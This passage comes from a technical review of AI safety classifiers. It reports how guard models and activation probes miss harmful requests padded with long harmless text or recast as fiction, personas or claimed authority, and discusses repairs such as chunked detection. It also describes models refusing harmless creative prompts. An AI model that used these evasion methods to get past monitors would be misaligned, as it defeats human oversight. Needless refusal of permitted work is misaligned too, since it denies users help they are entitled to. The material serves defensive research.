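| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66% | 26% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 41% | 7% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

In 11 of the 15 configurations, the guard flagged fewer harmless texts as well as fewer harmful ones. These guards rated long texts as safer whatever they contained, so a lower threshold for long texts would recover some, but not all, of the lost recall. In the bell-curve model from the first section, restoring Llama Guard 3's original false positive rate at 32,768 words would raise its recall from 14.5% to about 36%, still far below its 66% recall at 256 words.

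ShieldGemma labelled every text safe at both 16,384 and 32,768 words, whether or not it was harmful. This suggests a model working beyond the length it can handle more than it suggests gradual dilution. Detection also didn't fall steadily for every guard, since one of Nvidia's flagged 17% of harmful texts at 4,096 words and 25% at 32,768.

WildGuard's false positives have a different cause. At 32,768 words, about 40% of its outputs didn't follow the required format, so the scoring program couldn't read a verdict from them. Chen and colleagues counted each unreadable output as the wrong answer, which made it a miss on a harmful text and a false positive on a harmless one. Another Nvidia guard had the same problem in 36% of cases, and two more configurations, including gpt-oss-safeguard, in about 7%. A developer could treat an unreadable verdict as a flag, so not all of these misses would occur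 in practice. But format failures can't explain the overall pattern, because recall also fell by an average of 50 points in the other 11 configurations, where fewer than 0.3% of outputs were unreadable.

The texts were artificial. Few real users put a request in the middle of unrelated encyclopaedia articles, though recall also fell when Chen and colleagues used other kinds of filler. They had removed everything that a guard model flagged as suspicious, so the surrounding text was probably blander than real documents, and real documents would produce more false positives. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to a working service. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because it was the same in every configuration.

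### What changes inside the guard models

Chen and colleagues then examined six of the guard models at the token where each computes its verdict. They measured the share of that token's attention that went to the harmful passage, averaged over every layer and head. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, that share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model. The share rose in the control, where the harmful sample filled the text.

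The fall is much smaller than the simple formula predicts. In the table above, the request's share of attention drops by a factor of 27 over a similar range, and its share of the text by a factor of 128. The formula describes a model with one head that has a fixed preference for harmful tokens, whereas real models have hundreds of heads that behave differently. In these six guards, the 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage supplied 28% to 52% of the attention it received. Some heads kept favouring the passage over its surroundings at every length. Most of these heads already existed in the general language models from which developers made the guards, and safety training strengthened their focus.

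As attention to the passage fell, the guards' scores also shifted away from "unsafe". Chen and colleagues measured the margin, which is the model's internal score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". A guard flags the text when the margin is positive. On harmful texts, the average margin shrank in all six models as the surrounding text grew, and in several models the margin fell below zero for many texts. The control showed no general decline. Across the 48 combinations of model and length, and after allowing for length, attention correlated with the margin at 0.65, and the margin correlated with recall at 0.83. These correlations fit the dilution account, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause, and they come from only six models.

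Their direct interventions are better evidence. In texts of 8,192 words or more, the six guards flagged 47.8% of the harmful samples. This rose to 70.2% when the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, and fell to 24.0% when they left only an equally long piece of the harmless text visible. So shortening the text doesn't help unless the harmful part remains. The guards flagged that 24.0% with nothing harmful visible, which suggests that some of the original 47.8% were also false alarms. If so, dilution does more damage than the recall figures imply.

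In a final test, they multiplied the attention from the verdict token to the harmful passage in the 5% of heads that most reliably focused on that passage. Multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This shows that attention in the selected heads influences the verdict. But the gain was less than a third of the gain from removing the surrounding text, so the harmless text must also interfere in other ways, perhaps by changing how the model represents the passage before it reaches a verdict.

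### When a single document is enough

Surrounding text can mislead a safety classifier well before it becomes long. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. Five guard models classified 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia extracts. The extracts changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across models. Nearly three quarters of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the average false negative rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

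Adding one extract caused most of the changed verdicts, and increasing the number to ten changed few more. She and colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. Their prompts were much shorter than the longest ones in *LongGuard*, but by the dilution arithmetic, ten extracts should still change clearly more verdicts than one.

With more extracts, a larger share of some guards' changed verdicts went from right to wrong, which the total number of changes doesn't show. For Llama Guard 4, that share rose from 55.1% with one extract to 94.7% with ten, and for Llama Guard 3 it rose from 50.4% to 75.1%. A little added text changed these guards' verdicts in both directions, but more of it changed them mainly to "safe", as dilution would. The number of extracts made little difference to the two general-purpose OpenAI models in the test. The first extract may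 cause errors by making the prompt unlike the short, plain requests on which developers train and test most guards, with dilution adding to the effect as the text grows.

### Position in the text

Real guard models are also sensitive to where the harmful passage lies, especially in long texts. The averaging example and the attention formula both leave out position. In the prompts that Chen and colleagues tested, the gap in recall between easier and harder positions grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. Most of the figures above are averages over positions, so they overstate how well a guard detects harmful passages in the harder positions.

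Guard models may miss harmful requests in long text partly because of how they reach a verdict. Most process text in one direction, so they interpret each token using only the tokens before it, and they are trained to predict a single verdict token. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard that hides some of the words in a text and tries to reconstruct them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Whichever assumption gives the better reconstruction becomes the verdict. This guard can use the words on both sides of each gap, and its training covers the whole text instead of one token.

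Lek and colleagues moved the decisive passage around while adding more and more uninformative text. Their guard's F1 score stayed close to its best at every position, while several conventional guards did much worse at some positions as the text grew. The guards also differed in their training data and underlying models, so the comparison doesn't prove that reconstruction caused the difference in scores.

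## Can detection in long text be repaired?

A classifier can avoid dilution by scoring a long text in short pieces and flagging the whole text if it flags any piece. A harmful request then makes up a large part of at least one piece, however much harmless text surrounds it. But every harmless piece adds another chance of a false positive, so a long harmless text is much more likely to be flagged than a short one.

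### Checking a text in pieces

*HaloGuard 1.0* divides long text into overlapping pieces, so that a request cut off at the end of one piece appears whole in the next. If each piece has 4,096 tokens and starts 2,048 tokens after the one before, any passage of up to 2,048 tokens lies entirely within at least one piece. A 10,000-token text then needs four runs of the classifier instead of one. The extra runs add delay, so the method is intended mainly for monitoring that doesn't hold up the user's request.

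The effect on false positives is easy to calculate if errors on different pieces are independent. When the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless pieces, a harmless text of *n* pieces passes only if all *n* pass, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The false positive rate for whole texts is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A 32,000-token text splits into 125 pieces of 256 tokens. With a 1% false positive rate per piece, the classifier would flag about 72% of harmless texts of this length. At 0.1% per piece, it would flag about 12%.

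To flag only 1% of these texts, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.008% per piece. The last column of the table shows how this lower rate affects recall in the bell-curve model from the first section, where a classifier with a 1% false positive rate catches 90% of harmful requests.

| Pieces | Length in tokens | Harmless texts flagged at 1% per piece | Harmless texts flagged at 0.1% per piece | Rate per piece needed to flag 1% of texts | Recall at that rate |
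|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 2,560 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 70% |
| 125 | 32,000 | 72% | 12% | 0.008% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 256,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.001% | 26% |

Scoring each piece separately is still much better than averaging. When a text grows from 125 pieces to 1,000, averaging reduces the harmful passage's effect to about an eighth of what it was. With separate scoring, the harmful piece keeps its full score, and the threshold has to rise only slowly as the text grows.

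### When false positives cluster

Errors on pieces of the same text are rarely independent, because the pieces share a subject and a style. A classifier that wrongly flags one page of a security manual will probably flag others, while it may flag nothing in a cookbook. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold whatever the dependence. If the classifier wrongly flags a piece with probability *p*, the probability that it wrongly flags at least one of a text's *n* pieces lies between *p* and *np*, capped at 100%. It equals *p* if the classifier always flags either every piece of a text or none, and *np* if it never flags two pieces of the same text.

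For example, suppose that all the false positives fall in one document in twenty, and that the classifier flags 20% of the pieces in those documents. The rate per piece is still 1% overall, but with 125 pieces per document, the classifier flags about 5% of documents instead of 72%. But it flags practically every document of the affected kind, so it blocks the same users repeatedly.

Errors do seem to cluster in practice. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues tested an activation probe on recorded sessions of AI agents, divided into labelled passages. In wholly harmless sessions, the probe flagged 0.80% of passages. Their totals imply about 13 passages per session, so if errors were independent, the probe would have flagged about 10% of these sessions. It flagged 5.4%. Differences in session length could explain some of the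 gap, but clustering probably explains much of it.

A developer can allow for clustering without measuring it by applying the false positive budget to whole texts, using the highest piece score in each. This takes a lot of data, because pieces from one text don't count as independent examples. Gao shows that to be 95% confident of a false positive rate no higher than *α*, a developer needs at least

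ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *α*)

independent harmless texts. That is 59 texts for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The texts must also be representative. In one of Gao's tests on AI agents, thresholds meant to give false alarms on at most 10% of tasks gave them on 18.7% to 20.0% of new ones.

### Two repairs for guard models

Chen and colleagues tested piece-by-piece checking, which they call chunked detection, on six guard models. Their program cuts a text into non-overlapping pieces of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if the guard flags any piece. It uses only the guard's output, so it works with almost any model.

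Their other repair, attention sharpening, leaves the text whole and changes how the guard distributes its attention. It acts on the small share of attention heads that most consistently give the harmful passage more weight than its surroundings. It divides those heads' attention scores by a number *τ* below 1 before the softmax step, so a score advantage of *d* becomes *d*/*τ*. In the previous section's example, a 50-token request among 32,000 harmless tokens got 3% of the attention with an advantage of 3. With *τ* = 0.5, the advantage becomes 6 and the share rises to 39%. The developer needs access to the guard's internals but doesn't have to know where the harmful passage is.

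Neither repair requires retraining. Chen and colleagues used 70% of their samples to choose the settings for each guard and tested on the rest. The settings varied with the text's length and whether it was a prompt or an answer. They ran the unmodified guard first and applied a repair only if the guard hadn't flagged the text.

The table gives the average results for the six guards. The two sets of long attacks contain no harmless texts, so the figures for them are recall. The other figures are F1 scores.

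| Test set | Original guards | Chunked detection | Attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in Wikipedia text | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Long attacks, first set (recall) | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Long attacks, second set (recall) | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| AI answers in Wikipedia text, first set | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| AI answers in Wikipedia text, second set | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Chunked detection raised scores by an average of 21.8 points across the five sets, and sharpening raised them by 12.6. On the first set, chunked detection also removed most of the effect of length. With it, the guards' F1 score fell from 85.0 at 256 words to 79.4 at 32,768, whereas without it, the score fell from 82.7 to 40.2. Both repairs also helped when the surrounding text was conversation, computer code or Chinese.

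The gains varied widely between guards. Two Nvidia models gained about 40 points each from chunked detection, while PolyGuard lost 0.1 and the strict version of Qwen3Guard gained 1.8. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gained only 1.3 and 1.6 points from sharpening. Both had scored above 75 on every test set before the repairs, so they had less to gain. On the first set of attacks, more than half of the average improvement came from one guard, YuFeng-XGuard, whose recall rose from 10.6% to 100%. It had failed to give a readable verdict on 88% of those prompts, so most of its gain came from restoring its output format.

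The extra recall came with more false positives. On the held-out Wikipedia samples, the share of harmless texts flagged rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunked detection and to 21.9% with sharpening. This increase barely affects F1, because more than half the texts in that set are harmful, unlike in real traffic.

The size of the pieces matters for the same reason. When Chen and colleagues cut texts of 32,768 words into pieces of a fixed size, the guards flagged 45% of harmless texts cut into 128 pieces and 75% of those cut into 512. The surrounding text was the same screened Wikipedia material, so the guards might wrongly flag more ordinary documents. At this length, pieces of 256 words gave the best F1 score, although shorter pieces would have diluted a harmful passage less.

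Chunked detection made the guards process 1.4 times as many tokens as a single check at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768. Sharpening took 1.5 to 1.8 times as much computation as a single check. A developer who can't modify the guard has to use chunked detection, while sharpening suits one who has less computing power available or can tolerate fewer false positives.

### Pooling the scores in a probe

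An activation probe can score every token of a text with almost no extra computation, so the choice of pooling rule is especially important. Kramár and colleagues compared several rules in their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single requests. Cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled the short attacks, and the harmless examples included samples of ordinary traffic. The researchers also set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on very long ones, which they made by surrounding harmless coding questions or harmful requests with publicly available code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

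The researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks to prevent overlap with the training data, which left 436. The miss rates they report for the probes trained on short text are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, so a difference of one percentage point amounts to only two or three prompts.

In the formulas below, *s*ⱼ is the probe's score for token *j* and *n* is the number of tokens. Some rules also use a learned importance *a*ⱼ. The formulas show one head, but most of the probes have several, each with its own scores, and add up their results.

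- The plain average gives every token the same weight: (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.
- The attention-weighted average gives more weight to tokens with high importance: (e^(*a*₁) *s*₁ + … + e^(*a*ₙ) *s*ₙ) / (e^(*a*₁) + … + e^(*a*ₙ)).
- The highest score ignores every other token: max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ).
- The moving average updates a running score at each token, *m*ⱼ = 0.5*s*ⱼ + 0.5*m*ⱼ₋₁, starting from *m*₀ = 0. The highest value of *m*ⱼ becomes the score for the text.
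- The rolling window applies the attention-weighted average to every run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest result.

| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest score, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
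| Rolling window (the selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Both kinds of average over the whole text missed almost all long attacks, as expected when harmless text dilutes the score of the harmful part. Taking the highest score solved that problem but flagged most harmless long prompts. Independent errors on only two tokens in a million would flag about 82% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. The result also depended on the probe, as a version with fewer heads missed 0.4% of long attacks and flagged 7.8% of the harmless prompts.

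The rolling window works better than the highest-score rule because one wrongly scored token can't usually trigger it. In the earlier example, harmful tokens scored +4 and harmless ones −1, and the filter flagged anything above 0. A window of ten tokens inside the harmful request averages +4, however long the surrounding text is. If one harmless token scores +4 by mistake, the highest-score rule flags the text, but a plain average over a ten-token window gives (4 − 9) / 10 = −0.5, so the text passes. The real probe weights tokens by importance, so a wrongly scored token can count for more, but the other tokens in the window still affect the average.

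A window of ten tokens would be far too short for a guard model that had to judge those words alone. A probe can work with a window that short because the protected model computes each token's activations using the text before it, so the activations already contain some of the wider context.

Kramár and colleagues chose this probe after comparing results on the test prompts, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance. They studied only one kind of misuse and only Gemini 2.5 models, which are no longer current. The exact rates may not hold for newer models, but the averages fail because of their formulas, so that failure is likely to recur.

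### Training on long text

Training on long prompts can also make a weak pooling rule effective. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data, the attention-weighted probe missed 1.3% of long attacks instead of 87.9%, and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. It had learned to give the relevant tokens enough weight to stand out in a very long text.

Training this way cost 22 times as much as training on short text. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to keep moving data in and out during training. The expense matters most to a developer who trains many probes. They trained each design in their main comparison from 100 random starting points, and used an automated search to try about 2,500 more designs. The rolling window gave them similar results on long prompts without the extra cost.

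Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI did train on long text. Their probe, which protects the company's Beam model, has about 350,000 parameters. It summarises the session in 128 numbers that it updates at every token, and it can learn what to keep in that summary instead of following a fixed averaging rule. Half of the training sessions were longer than 18,600 tokens, and the longest had about 221,000. The researchers labelled each session passage by passage, and set the probe's threshold for flagging based on the share of whole harmless sessions it flagged.

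At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions. At a 1% limit, it detected 65.0%, compared with 43.4% for an attention-weighted probe trained on the same data. The gap was smaller when the probes only had to identify which sessions contained harm, so retaining information from earlier text seems to help most with locating the harmful passages.

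The probe also flagged few of 3,217 ordinary, harmless coding sessions, some as long as 1.02 million tokens. It flagged 0.56% at the looser threshold and 0.09% at the stricter one. These rates are far below the limits because Alfano and colleagues had set the thresholds on harder sessions, many of them about security. But the looser threshold flagged 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment data.

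### Evidence spread across a text

Dilution is largely an engineering problem. The selected Gemini probe missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, so length was no longer its main weakness, although the two sets contained different requests. It did much worse on short prompts that presented an attack as part of a story.

False positives are harder to eliminate. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, well above the 0.1% or less that a large service might accept for automatic refusals. When Kramár and colleagues chose a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 0.4%, but the probe missed 10.0% of long attacks, up from 3.0%. A service could accept a higher false-positive rate for million-token prompts if few users send them, but most of the errors would affect users who regularly work with large codebases.

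Most of these repairs also depend on some short part of the text looking harmful when scored. A guard model that checks pieces separately can't connect a detail near the beginning with a question near the end, even if the two are harmful only in combination. Larger pieces would keep more related details together, but they would also bring back dilution. Probes have an advantage here because activations carry information forward from earlier text, but Alfano and colleagues found that detection declined as more text preceded a harmful passage, both for their probes and for general language models used as classifiers. They couldn't attribute the decline to length alone, because the content also differed and only 29 sessions had passages with at least 128,000 tokens before them.

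## Why do fiction, role-play and claimed purposes mislead classifiers?

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3.0% of attacks hidden in very long text, but 42.5% of attacks rewritten as short stories. The stories added far less text, so dilution can't explain most of that difference. They also changed the request's apparent purpose.

A framing is the fictional, role-play, academic or professional setting in which a user puts a request. It can lower a classifier's score because it adds words and a style that mostly accompany harmless requests in the training data, and because it includes a claim about the user's purpose that the classifier can't check.

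### Four kinds of framing

Psychologists have long known that people react differently to the same fact depending on how it is presented, for example when a doctor speaks of 90% survival instead of 10% mortality. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to prompts, treating each one as a combination of a goal, the task the user wants done, and a framing, the way the user presents it.

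The table uses a bread recipe as a harmless stand-in for the information requested.

| Framing | What it changes in the text | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Characters, a setting and a plot surround the request | If a baker in the story gives exact quantities and times, the reader can bake the loaf |
| Assigned persona | The user gives the model a role, such as a master baker, and asks it to answer in that role | The recipe works whatever voice the model uses |
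| Academic or hypothetical purpose | The request uses the language of study or supposition | An explanation detailed enough to test in a classroom is detailed enough to use in a kitchen |
| Claimed authority | The user states a job, a qualification or a permission | The recipe is the same whether or not the user works in a bakery |

Sometimes a framing does make a request harmless. A novelist may want only the smell of the bakery and no quantities. Zaratiana and colleagues found a benchmark prompt, labelled harmful, that asked for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, the hobbit in *The Lord of the Rings*. The licence doesn't exist, so nobody's privacy is at risk. A request's harm depends on whether the answer would still work outside the story.

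Farzam and colleagues also offer a simple model of how framing might change a language model's decision to answer. In their model, the goal determines the benefits and drawbacks of answering, and the framing determines how much weight each one gets. Suppose a request counts +3 for usefulness and −5 for danger, and the language model answers if the weighted total is above 0. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is −1 and the language model refuses. If a framing shifts the weights to 0.8 for usefulness and 0.2 for danger, the total is +1.4 and the language model answers, although the request is as useful and as dangerous as before. The researchers assume that language models behave this way, and they use that assumption to motivate their detector.

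### Words that usually accompany harmless requests

Classifiers learn which words predict each label, so the vocabulary of fiction can count towards "harmless" just as alarming words count towards "harmful". In the earlier example, a strongly suspicious word added about 2.9 to a simple classifier's score. If each of ten story words is twice as common in harmless prompts as in harmful ones, each changes the score by ln(1/2), or about −0.69. Together they lower it by about 6.9, which more than cancels the suspicious word. This sum exaggerates the effect, because story words tend to occur together and so aren't ten separate pieces of evidence.

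Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of fiction by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each of their short attack prompts as a story that naturally included the attack. Rewriting could have made a harmful prompt harmless, so they used an automatic grader to check that the model's response was still harmful. They also tested published jailbreaks applied to the same attacks.

| Classifier | Plain attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Narrative rewrites missed |
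|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

The percentages are consistent with 431 prompts in each of the plain and narrative sets. If so, rewriting the prompts as narratives raised misses from 37 to 89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 37 to 183 for the probe.

Unlike the stories, the published jailbreaks were easier for the probe to catch than the plain attacks. Many jailbreaks leave unusual features in the text that probably made the prompts look more suspicious, and a well-written story has none of these. Nearly all the probe's training examples were short, direct requests, so its poor result on stories may also come partly from their unfamiliar style. Training on more stories might improve it.

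Some probes in the same study were much better at catching the narratives. The best two missed 3.9% and 14.2% of them, but they also flagged 70% and 75% of harmless conversations about security. They seem to have been more likely to flag anything about security, rather than better at detecting harmful requests within a story.

### Guard models that learn the frame

A classifier can also learn to treat a framing as a sign of harm if its training data contains many harmful prompts in that framing and few harmless ones. It will then do well on tests that contain only harmful prompts, so a fair test also has to include harmless requests in the same framing.

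Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, ran such a test on 15 models, 13 of them built as guards. They placed 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones in each of five fictional scenes, using the wording of a published attack. They then reworded this fictional framing without changing its logic and repeated the test with the harmful prompts. The table gives averages over the five scenes.

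| Guard model | Harmful prompts missed, no frame | Harmful prompts missed, original frame | Harmless prompts flagged, original frame | Harmful prompts missed, reworded frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 (2B) | 1% | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Granite Guardian 3 (8B) | 0% | 0% | 98% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 8% | 66% | 0% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 1% | 8% | 11% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 28% | 27% | 0% | 76% |
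| Average of all 15 models | 7% | 27% | 26% | 75% |

IBM's two Granite Guardian models flagged every harmful prompt in the original frame, but they also flagged nearly every harmless one, because they were reacting to the frame. When Bassani and Sanchez changed the frame's wording, the smaller model missed 84% of the harmful prompts.

Llama Guard 2 made the opposite mistake. The original frame raised the share of harmful prompts it missed from 8% to 66%, and the classifier flagged none of the harmless prompts.

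ShieldGemma's results are harder to explain. The original frame barely changed its miss rate and caused no false positives, as one would expect if the model ignored the story and classified only the request. But the reworded frame raised its miss rate to 76%. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that both the Granite and ShieldGemma models had been trained on this attack or something similar. The false positives support that explanation for Granite but not for ShieldGemma, because a model that had learned to recognise the frame as an attack should have flagged harmless prompts in it too.

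The test was small and its harmful prompts were blunt, so Bassani and Sanchez warn that the good results don't prove robustness. The bad results are more informative, since a guard that misses a plainly harmful request because of the scene around it is unlikely to do better with a subtle one. However, the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer guards may have different weaknesses.

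Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed a sample of mistakes by their compact classifier, GLiGuard, and found that it had both missed harmful prompts and flagged harmless ones. Several of the harmful prompts it missed used elaborate stories or personas, and the researchers suggest that long, sophisticated narratives diluted the signs of harm. It also flagged a harmless prompt that opened with a phrase common in jailbreaks and asked the model to act as an experienced marketer.

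Zaratiana and colleagues also tried using a prompt's framing to judge whether it was harmful. GLiGuard can label a prompt with any of 11 attack strategies, including role-play, hypothetical framing and social engineering, which covers claims of authority. In one version, any such label made the verdict "harmful". This raised the average F1 score on five benchmarks only from 87.0 to 87.2, and lowered the score on one of them, from OpenAI, from 73.0 to 70.3. A rule based on the type of harm averaged 87.7, but adding the strategy labels to it reduced the average to 87.3. The researchers left the strategy labels out of the default verdict.

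There is less evidence about claimed purposes than about fiction. Qwen3Guard did much worse on Young's new prompts than on the public ones. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as professional work, but they also differed from the public prompts in other ways.

### What a claimed purpose is worth

Better training could make a classifier rely less on style, but it can't reveal the user's intent, because the user chooses what to say about it in the prompt. For example, GLiGuard flagged the prompt "How much is a fatal dose?" A nurse, a crime writer, a worried parent and a poisoner could all send those same words. The benchmark labels the prompt safe, but Zaratiana and colleagues think the flag was justified.

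The best a classifier can do is estimate how likely harm is, given the text. Bayes' rule gives the estimate. It starts with the odds that a request is harmful, then multiplies them by how much more common each piece of evidence is in harmful requests than in harmless ones:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (frequency in harmful requests / frequency in harmless requests)

Suppose a service receives one harmful request for every 1,000 harmless ones, and a request contains wording 200 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. The odds that the request is harmful rise to 200 to 1,000, or 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. Now suppose the user has set the request in a story, and among requests with this wording, a fictional frame is 20 times as common in harmless requests as in harmful ones. The odds fall to 1 to 100, and the probability to about 1%. A filter with a 10%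 threshold would flag the plain request and pass the fictional one.

As long as users are honest, the filter is right to treat the frame as a sign that a request is harmless. Suppose 1,200 requests contain the suspicious wording, of which 1,000 are harmless and 200 are harmful. If 20% of the harmless requests and 1% of the harmful ones use the frame, the framed requests will include 200 harmless ones and two harmful ones. Blocking every framed request would therefore stop 100 harmless requests for each harmful one.

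But the calculation depends on harmful users rarely using the frame, and nothing stops them. The next table keeps the 200 framed harmless requests and changes only the number of harmful users who use the frame. The filter's estimate stays the same because it comes from old data.

| Harmful requests that use the frame, of 200 | All framed requests | Share of framed requests that are harmful | Filter's estimate |
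|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 202 | 1% | 1% |
| 40 | 240 | 17% | 1% |
| 100 | 300 | 33% | 1% |
| 200 | 400 | 50% | 1% |

With 40 harmful requests, the frame is equally common among harmful and innocent users, so it carries no information and the probability returns to 17%. With more than 40, the frame becomes a sign of harm, and an honest novelist looks more suspicious than someone who gives no reason. The developer can retrain the filter on newer data, but harmful users can then switch to another frame.

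An unverified claim about purpose is what economists call "cheap talk", a statement that anyone can make without effort or penalty. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie, but someone who wants a dangerous answer has one. Criminals have told AI models that they had permission to attack a system. A claimed purpose is better evidence when lying about it is harder than telling the truth, for example when the company checks the user's identity.

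### Why blocking fiction is no answer

A developer could set the filter to block all fictional framings, but this would block a great many harmless requests, because many people use AI to write fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English-language conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users of two free chatbots built on ChatGPT's models had agreed to share. In 35% of the conversations, the user's prompts contained "story", "dialogue", "script" or "scene".

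Those keywords are a crude measure, because programmers also write scripts and many requests for fiction contain none of the four words. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a language model to label requests for fiction, and checked its labels by reading 300 conversations. The model labelled 34% of conversations as fiction, almost the same share as the keyword search, but the two sets of conversations overlapped by only about half. A filter that blocked fiction by keyword would block many conversations unrelated to fiction and miss much of the fiction.

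The figure also depends on a few very active users. About 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the figure fell to 7.1%. The chatbots required no account, so their users may not be typical either. Even 7.1% is about 70 times the 0.1% of ordinary conversations that a large service might tolerate refusing by mistake.

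Fiction doesn't always make a conversation look harmless. In the same data, automatic moderation tools had labelled 35% of the fiction conversations toxic, compared with about 7% of the rest. Sexually explicit material, which made up 27% of the fiction, probably accounts for much of the difference. A fictional frame might therefore lower a classifier's estimate of the risk of a cyberattack but raise its estimate of the risk of sexual content, so one general rule about fiction wouldn't suit either case.

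Filters that give little weight to a fictional setting also make mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested AI models on tasks from the design of interactive stories and games. Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", even when the researchers tried again. Two of the prompts came from tasks about puzzles, one from tasks about rule systems and one from tasks about how a story progresses. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

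Koenitz and colleagues got past some of the models' refusals by repeating the request, but for others they had to state that the content was fictitious. The statement was true, and it is reasonable for a filter to take it into account. But a user with a harmful purpose could have written the same sentence, so requiring it adds little protection.

### Judging the content and ignoring the story

One reply is that a classifier can identify the information a user is requesting and assess whether it is dangerous, regardless of whether the story is true. A detailed recipe that would be harmful in a manual is just as harmful when a character recites it.

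This requires a classifier that can separate the goal of a request from its framing. Farzam and colleagues tried to do this using a language model's activations. They had GPT-4.1 write some prompts that kept the same goal but varied the framing, and others that kept the same framing but varied the goal. Including the originals, they had 6,269 prompts. They trained a small network to turn the activations for each prompt into two summaries, one for the goal and one for the framing.

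The separation was only partial. For Llama-3-8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal summary, and the framing for 18%. In the framing summary, the framing accounted for 22% and the goal for 18%, so that summary still reflected the goal almost as much as the framing.

Their detector also differs from the reply's proposal. It uses only the framing summary and flags prompts whose framing is unusual compared with about 1,200 harmless examples. The best version was right 74% to 94% of the time on eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier detector. Because it doesn't use the goal, it can detect attacks about unfamiliar subjects, but it may also flag a novelist's unusual premise and miss a harmful request in an ordinary setting. The experiment shows that models contain some separate information about content and story, but it doesn't show that a filter can judge the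 content reliably.

A prompt also doesn't determine how much detail the answer will contain. A request for a scene in a bakery could produce a few lines about warm crust or a complete recipe. Kramár and colleagues needed the model's response to confirm that their rewritten prompts were still harmful, but an input classifier has to classify the prompt before the model responds.

OpenAI now trains its own models by judging their answers, instead of teaching them to refuse when the user's intent looks bad. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method, which rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones according to their severity. In comparisons of GPT-5 with the older o3, the method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and more helpful, and the remaining failures were less severe.

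### When the same information helps and harms

Dual-use requests are the hardest case for a classifier that ignores the story and considers only the information requested, because the same information has both good and bad uses. Developers ask AI models to find security weaknesses in their code so that they can fix them, while an attacker wants to find the same weaknesses to exploit them. If the two requests are otherwise identical, the classifier must block both or allow both.

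Which is better depends on the probability of harm and on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the user intends harm, *B* the benefit of answering an honest user and *H* the damage from answering a harmful one. Answering does more good than harm on average if

*H* / *B* < (1 − *p*) / *p*

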